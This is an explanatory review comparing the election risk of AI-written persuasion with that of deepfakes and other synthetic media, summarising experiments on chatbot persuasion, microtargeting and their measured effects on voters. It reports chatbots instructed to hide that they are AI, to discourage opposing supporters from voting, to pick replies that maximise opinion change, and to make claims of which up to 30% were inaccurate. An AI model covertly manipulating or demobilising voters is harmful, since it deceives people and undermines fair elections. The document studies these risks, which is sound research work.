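# AI-written persuasion and synthetic imagery: which is the larger risk to elections?

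## What is being compared and how influence on voters is measured

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. People trying to influence an election can use it to write persuasive text or to fabricate pictures, voices and footage, and researchers disagree about which use deserves more concern. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026), written for a scientific consortium called the International Panel on the Information Environment, argues that the focus on deepfakes misses a larger danger in AI-written text. Other researchers doubt that either has had much effect on elections. *Don't Panic Yet*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reviews recent national elections and concludes that other factors, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, largely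 overshadowed AI.

### Text and synthetic media

AI-written persuasion comes from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text and can hold a conversation. The simplest form is a single message, such as a post, article or leaflet, that a voter reads once and cannot reply to. Microtargeting tailors such a message to what the sender knows about an individual or a narrow group. In a persuasive conversation, an LLM instructed to change someone's view argues back and forth with that person. Two other forms depend on concealment. With an undeclared bot, people believe they are dealing with a human. In stealth persuasion, users know the assistant is a machine but not that someone has instructed it to slip arguments into ordinary conversations.

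American campaigns already send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and volunteers hold two-way conversations with voters on texting platforms, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). An LLM could take the volunteer's place without the voter noticing any change in the medium.

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that someone has made or altered with AI. They include cloned voices and deepfakes, which realistically show a real person saying or doing something they did not. They also include campaign advertisements that nobody would mistake for a recording, such as an openly artificial scene of a ruined city under the other party's rule. A count of synthetic media in an election therefore includes material that is not deceptive, and it leaves out cheapfakes, which mislead without AI through ordinary editing or a false caption on a genuine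 picture.

Audio is hard to classify when a machine both speaks and argues, as in an AI phone call. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) defines generative AI by its output and lists audio beside text, images and video, which does not resolve the difficulty. Such calls are best classified by how they influence listeners. A call that depends on listeners believing they hear a particular politician belongs with synthetic media, while one in which an LLM argues in a voice that imitates nobody counts as a persuasive conversation.

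### Honest persuasion and deception

Campaigns can use both AI-written text and synthetic media honestly or dishonestly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around that process by deceiving them. A chatbot that wins over a voter by accurately explaining a candidate's tax plan has done what a good canvasser does, so a large effect of this kind is not in itself a harm.

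A dishonest method that many people would object to can still add nothing to a message's persuasive effect. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The chatbot presented itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others. Posing as a human made a difference of 0.00 points on a five-point scale immediately after the conversation, with a standard error of 0.033.

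Real cases often mix accurate and false claims. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers told chatbots to stick to the facts when arguing for a candidate. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but some were false, and chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more false claims. Researchers cannot tell from an average shift in opinion how much of it came from the true claims and how much from the false ones.

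### Four outcomes

"Influencing an election" can mean changing at least four things: which candidate voters favour, whether they vote, whether they believe false claims (for instance, that a candidate accepted a bribe), and whether they trust the election. Trust here means confidence that the count was honest and that the evidence people saw during the campaign was real.

Preference and turnout are easily confused because campaigns want to influence both. 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* describes a 2024 US experiment in which chatbots were instructed to raise support for one candidate, and also to make that candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the opponent's supporters less likely. Success at one may be a poor guide to success at the other. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues,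 2026) compared 15 versions of a persuasive conversation with British adults and found no correlation between how far a version changed opinions of a petition and how many people it got to sign (r = 0.05). Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Fifteen data points cannot rule out a moderate correlation, and signing a petition is easier than voting. But the distinction between converting opponents and mobilising supporters is familiar in politics, and it matters because a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, while a supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home changes it by one.

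A fake can change what people believe without changing how they vote. For example, the people who accept a damaging fake about a candidate may already have planned to vote against that candidate. Trust can fall even if no particular fake succeeds, because knowing that convincing fakes exist gives people grounds to doubt what is real. It also gives politicians an excuse to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and the benefit they gain by doing so is called the liar's dividend.

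### From persuasion to votes

For preference and turnout, a simple formula connects what experiments measure with what happens in an election. Chen and colleagues start from a distinction by the political scientist John Zaller: a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. Adding the passage of time and the other side's efforts gives:

*net share of votes moved = (share of voters reached × change in vote among those reached × share of that change that lasts to election day) − what opponents cancel*

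Most AI experiments measure only the second factor. They recruit people, usually pay them, show them a message or chatbot, and question them immediately, so reach is complete by design and any effect has had no time to fade. Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive.

Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) made at least two statements to the bot. In their survey experiment, a conversation had raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points (pp) immediately and by about 5 pp a month later. They calculated that if 130 million American adults saw the same advertisement, about 1.1 million would hold a conversation and some 57,000 would still be persuaded a month later, or 0.04% of those who saw it. This estimate is generous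 because it counts a lasting change of opinion on one policy as a vote and assumes that people who answer an advertisement are as persuadable as paid survey-takers.

The calculation also depends heavily on guesses. For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated how many votes a persuasive video would yield if 42 million people saw it as an unskippable YouTube ad. The video had done about as well as the chatbot in the survey, but viewers at home pay less attention, so the researchers assumed that only 1% of the survey effect would carry over, and arrived at 21,000 votes. That 1% was the lowest figure offered by any of the 12 experts they consulted. The median answer was 14%, which would give 294,000 votes and put the video well ahead of the chatbot.

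Some measurements leave out the last term, cancellation by opponents. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) points out that when researchers randomise which individual voters a campaign contacts, the opposing campaign cannot tell who is in which group and so cannot respond only to the treated voters. Such an experiment measures the effect of contact before opponents respond, so cancellation cannot explain a null result. Even if the experiment finds a large effect, the total effect on the election could still be small, because the other side can usually buy the same tool.

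### Why four points are not 4% of votes

Experiments on support for candidates often report results in points on a preference scale, which news coverage easily misreports as votes. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the 2024 experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This does not mean that 3.9% of them changed their vote.

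Suppose 100 people place themselves on a scale from 0 (certain to vote for Trump) to 100 (certain to vote for Harris), and a conversation moves each of them up by 4 points. Someone who started at 10 is now at 14 and still votes for Trump. Only people who started between 46 and 50 cross the middle. If nobody started there, no votes change, and if all 100 people started at 48, all 100 votes change. The average shift would also be 4 points if four people swung from 0 to 100 and the other 96 didn't move, in which case 4% of votes would change. The average shift therefore isn't enough to work out how many votes changed, which depends on how many people started close enough to the middle to cross it.

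*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested arguments about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, and reports the results in several units. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. The researchers also treated one of their questions as a ballot proposal, counting "support" as a yes and anything else as a no, and the vote moved by 21 percentage points. Here the scale figure understates the change in votes, probably because a small step from neutral to mild support can turn a no into a yes.

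The same study also reports the effect as 0.36 standard deviations (SD), which measure a shift relative to how much people's answers normally vary. Kalla and Broockman roughly equate a 1 pp change in the vote with 0.02 SD in a race split 50–50, so 0.36 SD would be 18 pp, close to the 21 pp that Velez and colleagues found. This conversion works for a two-way choice in a close contest, but it can be badly misleading for a lopsided race or for feelings about a candidate.

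### Benchmarks from ordinary campaigning

Whether an AI effect counts as large depends on what campaigns achieve without AI. For advertising, the standard reference is *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020), which reports 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people. Over 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign, representative samples of Americans saw either current political advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance, then said how favourably they viewed the candidate and how they intended to vote.

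The average advertisement moved favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the direction its makers wanted. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size, so the effect on votes is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The favourability shift equals about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale, so vote choice moved less than favourability, the opposite of the result for basic income. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight errors in the article, none of which affects these averages.

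Coppock and colleagues also found that effects hardly varied with the sponsor, the state, the viewer's party or whether the advertisement attacked or promoted a candidate. However, *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, published by Political Science Now, draws on a larger archive in which some advertisements worked better than others by small but meaningful amounts. The archive covers 617 advertisements that 51 American campaigns tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. A campaign that tests many versions can therefore do somewhat better than average, and LLMs make versions cheap to produce.

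These advertising studies, like most AI experiments, put the message in front of participants, so their figures are a fair comparison for the second factor of the formula but no guide to the others. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) came closer to real conditions with a randomised test of digital advertisements that accumulated more than 1.1 million impressions. They measured actual Democratic vote share by precinct, and the effect was again small.

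Kalla and Broockman provide the benchmark for campaign contact, which includes door-to-door canvassing, phone calls, mail and some advertising. They pooled 40 existing field experiments, which are randomised studies of people in their everyday setting, and added nine of their own with a national canvassing organisation. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in a general election is zero. Based on the existing experiments close to election day, their best guess is that one voter is persuaded for every 800 contacted, and their most optimistic defensible figure is one in 175.

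With their own studies included, the average effect of personal contact in the last two months is 0.58 pp (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). For impersonal contact such as mail, it is 0.28 pp (−0.27 to 0.83). "Zero" here means an effect too small to detect. These intervals do not exclude an effect of half a point, which could decide a very close race.

Kalla and Broockman also examined whether changes in support last. In the 2016 Senate race in Ohio, canvassing in late summer raised support for the Democratic candidate by about 6 percentage points in a survey soon afterwards. Near election day, the gain among the same voters had vanished, and a new round of canvassing in the autumn had no immediate effect. Mailers and television advertising showed the same pattern in two other elections. Kalla and Broockman suggest that by the last weeks voters have heard the arguments and fallen back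 on party loyalty. Survey experiments on AI would miss that decline, because most take place away from a campaign or measure opinion immediately.

Voters are easier to persuade when they can't rely on party labels. The same canvassing organisation raised support for its candidate in a 2015 Democratic mayoral primary in Philadelphia by about 11 percentage points, and Kalla and Broockman found clear average effects across primaries and ballot measures. The organisation's canvassers also increased turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016, though their persuasion work there had no detectable effect on the presidential vote.

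A chatbot's effect on views of an obscure policy should be compared with the figures for ballot measures, because comparing it with those for a presidential race overstates the chatbot's relative influence. The AI experiments show a similar gap. Vargiu and Nai report shifts of about 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale for presidential candidates, and of more than 10 for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

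All of these benchmarks reflect what campaigns achieved with the methods they had. Kalla and Broockman allowed that campaigns might one day develop more persuasive messages, and experiments with AI-written text test whether LLMs have now produced them.

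## Experiments with single AI-written messages and microtargeting

Most experiments on AI-written text use the same design. Researchers recruit people online, ask how much they support a policy, and randomly assign each of them to read an AI-written argument for it, a human-written argument for it, or a text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing. Then they ask about the policy again. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average at the start, so any later difference too large to be chance comes from the text. The group that read the unrelated text shows how much answers drift without persuasion, while comparing the AI-written and human-written arguments shows whether the LLM adds anything to what campaigns could already write.

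### AI-written messages against human ones

LLMs did well on an early version of this test before most people had heard of them. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues collected six articles that journalists or researchers had exposed as covert propaganda from Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, one or two sentences from the original article and three unrelated propaganda pieces to imitate, and had it write its own version.

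In December 2021 the researchers asked 8,221 US adults whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, for instance that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Agreement was 24.4% among those who had read nothing on the topic, 47.4% among readers of the original propaganda and 43.5% among readers of GPT-3's articles. When the researchers wrote clearer prompts and counted only the best of three AI articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That figure is probably too high, because they chose the best articles using the same answers they then reported, and some of those articles will have done well by luck. The effects are much larger than those in later studies of single messages, probably because few respondents already had an opinion on such obscure claims.

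Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested messages about policies many people already had views on. They ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022, using messages of about 200 words from GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5. The human messages came from ordinary participants, who could win $100 for writing the most persuasive one. In two of the experiments, another group read AI messages that a different participant had chosen as the most convincing of five. The table shows how many more points, on a 0–100 scale, each group moved towards the policy than people who read an irrelevant text.

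| Policy | AI message | Human message | AI message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on smoking in public places | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Ban on assault weapons | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| One of four others, such as a carbon tax | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

The effects of the AI and human messages did not differ significantly for either policy. On smoking, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.60 points in favour of the human writers to 2.12 in favour of GPT-3. That is wide relative to a total effect of two to four points, so the result is consistent with rough equality or a moderate advantage for either side. Stronger Democrats changed their views more, and the AI messages worked better on people who already leaned towards the policy, so part of the average effect is firmer support among people who already favoured it.

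About 94% of the people who read an AI message thought a human had written it. They rated its author as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human authors, but less inclined to tell stories. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment suggesting that telling them an AI wrote the message might not have made it less persuasive.

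Bai and colleagues used models that soon became outdated, so better ones might be more persuasive than human writers. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave 25,982 US adults single messages on ten policies, written by 24 LLMs or by human researchers. A message from an LLM of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points on a 0–100 scale. None of the 24 LLMs was significantly more persuasive than the human messages. Some small models were about as persuasive as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the leading models of early 2024, which were probably dozens of times larger.

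The likely explanation is that extra size adds little once a model can reliably write clearly, stay on the subject and argue for the right side. The researchers' best-fitting curve implies that a model ten times the size of the largest they assumed would gain less than 1 pp. That projection covers only size, so it doesn't rule out gains from other changes, such as training a model specifically to persuade.

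Effects varied more between individual messages (SD 3.4 pp) than between the models that wrote them (SD 1.0 pp). A campaign would therefore gain more from finding its best message than from buying a better LLM, but people are poor at recognising that message. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, having a person choose from five AI messages added 0.94 points on average, a gain barely distinguishable from zero. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests one reason is that campaign staff tend to be younger and more political than the swing voters they write for, and mistake what works on them for what works in general.

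Pooled evidence also suggests that LLMs are about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found a difference of 0.02 SD in favour of the LLMs, which is effectively zero. Only seven of the 12 comparisons tested single messages, and the rest tested conversations. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, with some comparisons favouring the LLM and others the human.

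AI-written messages, then, appeal to campaigns mainly because they are cheap. Bai and colleagues think campaigns that cannot afford professional writers may use them most.

### How microtargeting works

LLMs might still outdo human writers by writing a different message for every voter, which no campaign staff could do by hand. Microtargeting became a public worry after the 2016 US election, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used data on some 50 million Facebook users to target political advertisements. The firm probably exaggerated its success.

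Microtargeting starts with what a campaign knows about each person. In an interview with the Oxford Internet Institute, the researcher Kobi Hackenburg said that reasonably well-funded campaigns usually hold voters' age, gender, location, occupation, education, political orientation, and voting and donation history. Consultancies and technology companies can add personality estimates and web browsing records.

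The campaign then has to match a message to each person. It can test a set of advertisements and send each voter the one that worked best on similar people, or it can use an LLM to generate a new message for each voter. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built a web application that did the latter in real time. Participants reported ten attributes, including religion, party and occupation. The application put up to nine of these into a prompt asking GPT-4 for an argument of around 200 words that would persuade such a person to take a given position. They instructed GPT-4 to suit its arguments, tone and style to the reader, but never to mention the personal details or reveal that it was an AI. The University of Oxford (2024) gives the example of a 28-year-old liberal woman with a degree and no religion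 and a 61-year-old religious conservative man who left education after high school, who would receive very different messages on the same issue.

This only helps if people respond differently to the same argument, and in a particular way. Suppose that half of a campaign's audience is young and half is old, and that it has two messages. Message A moves the old by 5 points and the young by 3, while message B moves them by 4 and 2. The old are easier to persuade, but A is the better message for both groups, so the campaign should send it to everyone and its data on age are useless. Now suppose that A moves the old by 5 and the young by 1, and B does the reverse. Sending either message to everyone yields 3 points on average, and sending each group its own message yields 5. In general:

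*gain from targeting = average effect when each group gets its own best message − average effect of the single best message sent to everyone*

Microtargeting has an advantage over sending everyone the best single message only if different messages work best in different groups. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's advertising experiments give reason to doubt that this happens often, since the ads' effects hardly varied with the viewer's party.

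A campaign must also know which message suits which voters. If the campaign in the second example sends each group the wrong message, each voter moves by 1 point, less than the 3 points from sending everyone the same message. A campaign choosing from the stock of tested advertisements has evidence to guide the match. An LLM writing new messages has to rely on what its training data imply about a group such as religious conservatives in their sixties.

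### Why the microtargeting studies disagree

Published experiments have variously found that tailoring a message makes it less persuasive, makes no difference, or makes it much more persuasive. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared the tailored message with.

Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with the most demanding alternative, a generic message that GPT-4 wrote to persuade anyone. Across 8,587 Americans and four issues, the generic message moved opinion by 6.20 pp on a 0–100 scale, correctly tailored messages by 4.83 pp, and messages tailored to attributes the reader did not have by 3.12 pp. The generic message's advantage was statistically significant over the wrongly tailored messages but not over the correctly tailored ones. Each additional attribute used in tailoring added 0.13 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero.

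In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reached a more worrying conclusion from four studies in the UK. They compared advertisements that fitted the reader's personality well with ones that fitted it badly, but did not include a generic message. The trait was openness to experience, roughly an appetite for novelty, measured with a questionnaire. For real Facebook advertisements, each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and advertisement lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.08 points on a five-point scale. When ChatGPT had rewritten the advertisements to appeal to more or less open people, the drop was 0.03 points. With GPT-3 it was 0.01 points, narrowly short of statistical significance.

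A message that fits its reader can do better than one that fits badly without doing better than a good generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports the same pattern for charity appeals. Wrongly personalised appeals raised the least money in both studies, while correctly personalised ones beat generic appeals in only one.

Simchon and colleagues asked participants to rate how persuasive each advertisement seemed, but did not measure whether their opinions changed. The researchers defend this by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions at r = 0.41, which leaves most of the variation in attitudes unexplained. They calculate that tailoring would win over about 2,500 of every 100,000 viewers, but "won over" means rating the advertisement above the midpoint of the scale, which is much weaker evidence of persuasion than a changed vote.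 A follow-up by Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit of a matched advertisement.

Microtargeting's clearest gain over a strong generic message comes from a study that did not use AI-written messages. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News) describes an experiment by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) on video advertisements about immigration reform and universal basic income. They tested the advertisements on more than 23,000 people and trained a machine-learning model on the results. Then they showed over 5,000 new participants an advertisement chosen by that model, the one that had done best overall, or one picked at random.

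Choosing each person's advertisement by a single characteristic, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. If the best advertisement moved opinion by 3 points, for example, the targeted ones would move it by about 5. Adding more characteristics brought no benefit, and targeting helped less in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. Tappin and colleagues had thousands of answers showing which advertisement worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 in the Hackenburg and Margetts experiment had to guess. Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that some of those guesses were stereotypes, because training can lead an LLM to assume, for example, that all Democrats hold the most common Democratic opinion.

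Tailoring may also change only a message's wording. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on teaching about politics in schools. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one based on their demographic details and opinions. Two more groups held a six-turn conversation with GPT-4. Nearly all versions moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation gave a clear advantage.

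The researchers then had another LLM summarise each text's core argument in a sentence, and found that the arguments were largely the same in every condition. The tailored messages therefore differed from the generic ones mainly in presentation. This suited the study's aim of isolating the effect of customisation, but left little room for the kind of gain in the two-message example, where different people need different arguments.

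In a debate, an LLM with personal data may be freer to choose what to argue about. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either another participant or GPT-4 online for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of ending closer to their opponent's side than people who debated a human.

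The 81% figure means that if we pick one participant from each group and set aside ties, the one who faced GPT-4 would end up agreeing more with their opponent about 64% of the time. It is not the share of participants who changed their minds. Without the data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was 21.9% and not statistically significant. Humans with the data did no better than humans without it.

Salvi and colleagues found no difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without personal data. They suggest that GPT-4 instead raised different issues with different people, which would explain why Argyle and colleagues, whose messages mostly made the same points, saw no gain. The evidence for this gain is weaker than it first appears. The comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal data uses only 150 debates of each kind and only just reaches statistical significance (P = 0.04). Participants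 also had to argue for a randomly assigned side, and in every condition except personalised GPT-4 they tended to finish more convinced of that side than when they started. Part of personalised GPT-4's advantage may therefore be that it limited this effect, which would not arise when somebody reads a leaflet.

On balance, these studies suggest that giving an LLM basic facts about a reader does little to make a single message more persuasive, and may make it less persuasive if the facts are wrong. A small gain remains possible. Argyle and colleagues could not reliably detect differences below about 1.5 percentage points, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of chatbots with some 77,000 British participants, found an average gain from personalisation of 0.43 points. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts reject the conclusion that AI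 cannot make personalisation work, because their study tried only one model and one way of prompting it.

### What happens outside the survey

These experiments cannot show whether people would read the messages in ordinary life, where a voter can delete an unknown sender's 200-word message about a carbon tax without finishing it. Argyle and colleagues accept that everyday distractions might shrink their effects, though they note that each participant saw the material only once, for a few minutes at most. Goldstein and colleagues think repetition could make real propaganda more persuasive than they estimated, because an LLM can supply many articles that tell the same story in different words. A survey with a single exposure cannot test either possibility, which is why Velez and colleagues took their experiment on AI persuasion into everyday use.

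Microtargeting is also harder outside a survey. In most of these experiments, participants had supplied their personal data themselves a few minutes earlier. Campaign records contain errors and gaps, and the results on wrongly tailored messages suggest that such errors make messages less persuasive. Campaigns also struggle to learn what works. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, points out that a company selling goods on Facebook can see who bought them and adjust its advertising, while a campaign rarely finds out whether an advertisement changed someone's mind or vote.

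Personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to contact than what to say. Campaigns use it to find undecided voters or supporters who often don't vote, and an LLM could help by writing to far more of them. The experiments cannot measure that benefit because the researchers chose who took part.

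## Experiments with persuasive chatbot conversations

Unlike a leaflet, an LLM can answer a voter's objections and keep offering new arguments for as long as the voter keeps replying. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain in persuasion from this in their six-turn conversations, but much larger experiments have since found one.

### Conversations about candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots during the campaigns for the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the US, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump) and said how likely they were to vote. The researchers asked some to choose the policy issue that mattered most to them, and others to choose a personal quality in a president, such as integrity.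 Everyone then explained their choice in their own words.

A chatbot received these answers and argued for either Harris or Trump over three rounds of messages. Its instructions were to be polite and rely on facts, and it could search the internet before replying. It also encouraged its candidate's supporters to vote and gave the other candidate's supporters reasons not to, such as that a single vote makes no difference.

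Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The experiment had no group that discussed an unrelated topic, so its cleanest comparison is between the two chatbots. People who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot finished 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked with the pro-Harris one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7).

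Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election took place that day. After the conversation, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. The average advertisement that Coppock and colleagues tested moved vote choice by 0.7 points. Even so, very few people changed their vote. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Lisa Argyle, who led the six-turn experiments, says that the chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

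The chatbots raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale, but their arguments for staying at home had no detectable effect on opposing voters. At least half of the participants had already put their likelihood at 100, so there was little room for it to rise.

The effects were much larger abroad. Among 1,530 Canadians, people who talked with a chatbot for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre finished 10 points further from the Liberal leader Mark Carney than people who talked with Carney's chatbot. The gap was also 10 points among 2,118 Poles who talked with chatbots for the presidential candidates Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. The share of Canadians intending to vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 5 percentage points with Carney's chatbot and 7 with Poilievre's. David Rand, a senior member of the team, told Waldron that the size of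 the effect was shocking.

One likely reason for the difference is that Americans had firmer opinions of their candidates. A referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025) pointed out that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics, and that people rarely revise their views of Trump. The team's fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation, because few people would have heard the issue debated for years. Strong opponents who talked with a chatbot that argued for legalisation finished 15 points more favourable than strong opponents whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. That comparison involves only 99 people, and its confidence interval runs from 6 to 24 points.

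Over a month after the American experiment, 84% of the participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues estimate that 34% of the shift in candidate preference remained. They compared each person's change at the follow-up with their change straight after the conversation. This method detects small effects more easily but gives up some of the protection of random assignment. Someone who marked the scale carelessly at first, then correctly both later times, would appear to have been lastingly persuaded.

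In the simpler comparison, between people who had talked with opposing chatbots, 26% of the original effect remained, and this remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A lasting effect on preference between two famous candidates is therefore plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

### Conversation against a single message

There is stronger evidence that these conversations shift opinions on policy for at least a month. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities tested 19 LLMs on 707 British political issues. They collected 76,977 responses in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an LLM that argued for a set position, while a control group had no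 persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but they averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes.

Some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead, which moved opinion by roughly 7 points, compared with 10 or more for a conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) further than a message from the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved it 3.6 points (52%) further. Among participants contacted again a month after talking with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

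Argyle and colleagues may have seen no such gain because their conversations mostly repeated the arguments of their single messages. An LLM that adds new material at every turn can present more than fits in a leaflet.

The British experiments also varied the LLM, the information it had about the participant and the instructions the researchers gave it. The table shows how much each change added to the shift in opinion, on the 0–100 scale.

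| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a single message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a "reward model", small and large open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Further training on 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
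| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The researchers trained the reward model, an LLM, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or foreign government that can't get a commercial chatbot to argue its case could therefore build a comparable one if it first collected enough conversations to train on.

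A developer's ordinary training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers' best-fitting curve predicts from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. Users cannot easily see such changes, because a company can update a model without changing its name.

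The researchers also estimated that combining the most effective model, training, instructions and personal information would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. These estimates are for the strongest of many conditions in a paid survey, so they are better read as a ceiling for LLMs of early 2025 than as a typical result.

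### Factual claims and their accuracy

The chatbots' success seems to depend largely on how many facts they offer. In the British experiments, the researchers gave each chatbot one of eight instructions, most of them taken from research on persuasion. One was to tell stories, another was to appeal to the participant's moral values, and another was to use "deep canvassing", which means asking open questions and listening without judging. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction.

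The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions.

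Lin and colleagues tested the same idea by telling chatbots not to use facts and evidence. The gap between people who had talked with opposing chatbots then fell from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and about 2 in Poland. These chatbots also raised fewer thought-provoking questions and answered fewer objections in advance, so the missing facts may not explain the whole drop. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots persuade people mainly by flattery or emotional pressure.

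A chatbot's claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the British experiments, 81% of claims passed an automated fact-check, but the share fell when chatbots tried to make more claims. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of conditions, the chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. Rand's explanation, in Science News, is that a chatbot asked for many facts will "eventually" run out of good ones and add some that are not so good.

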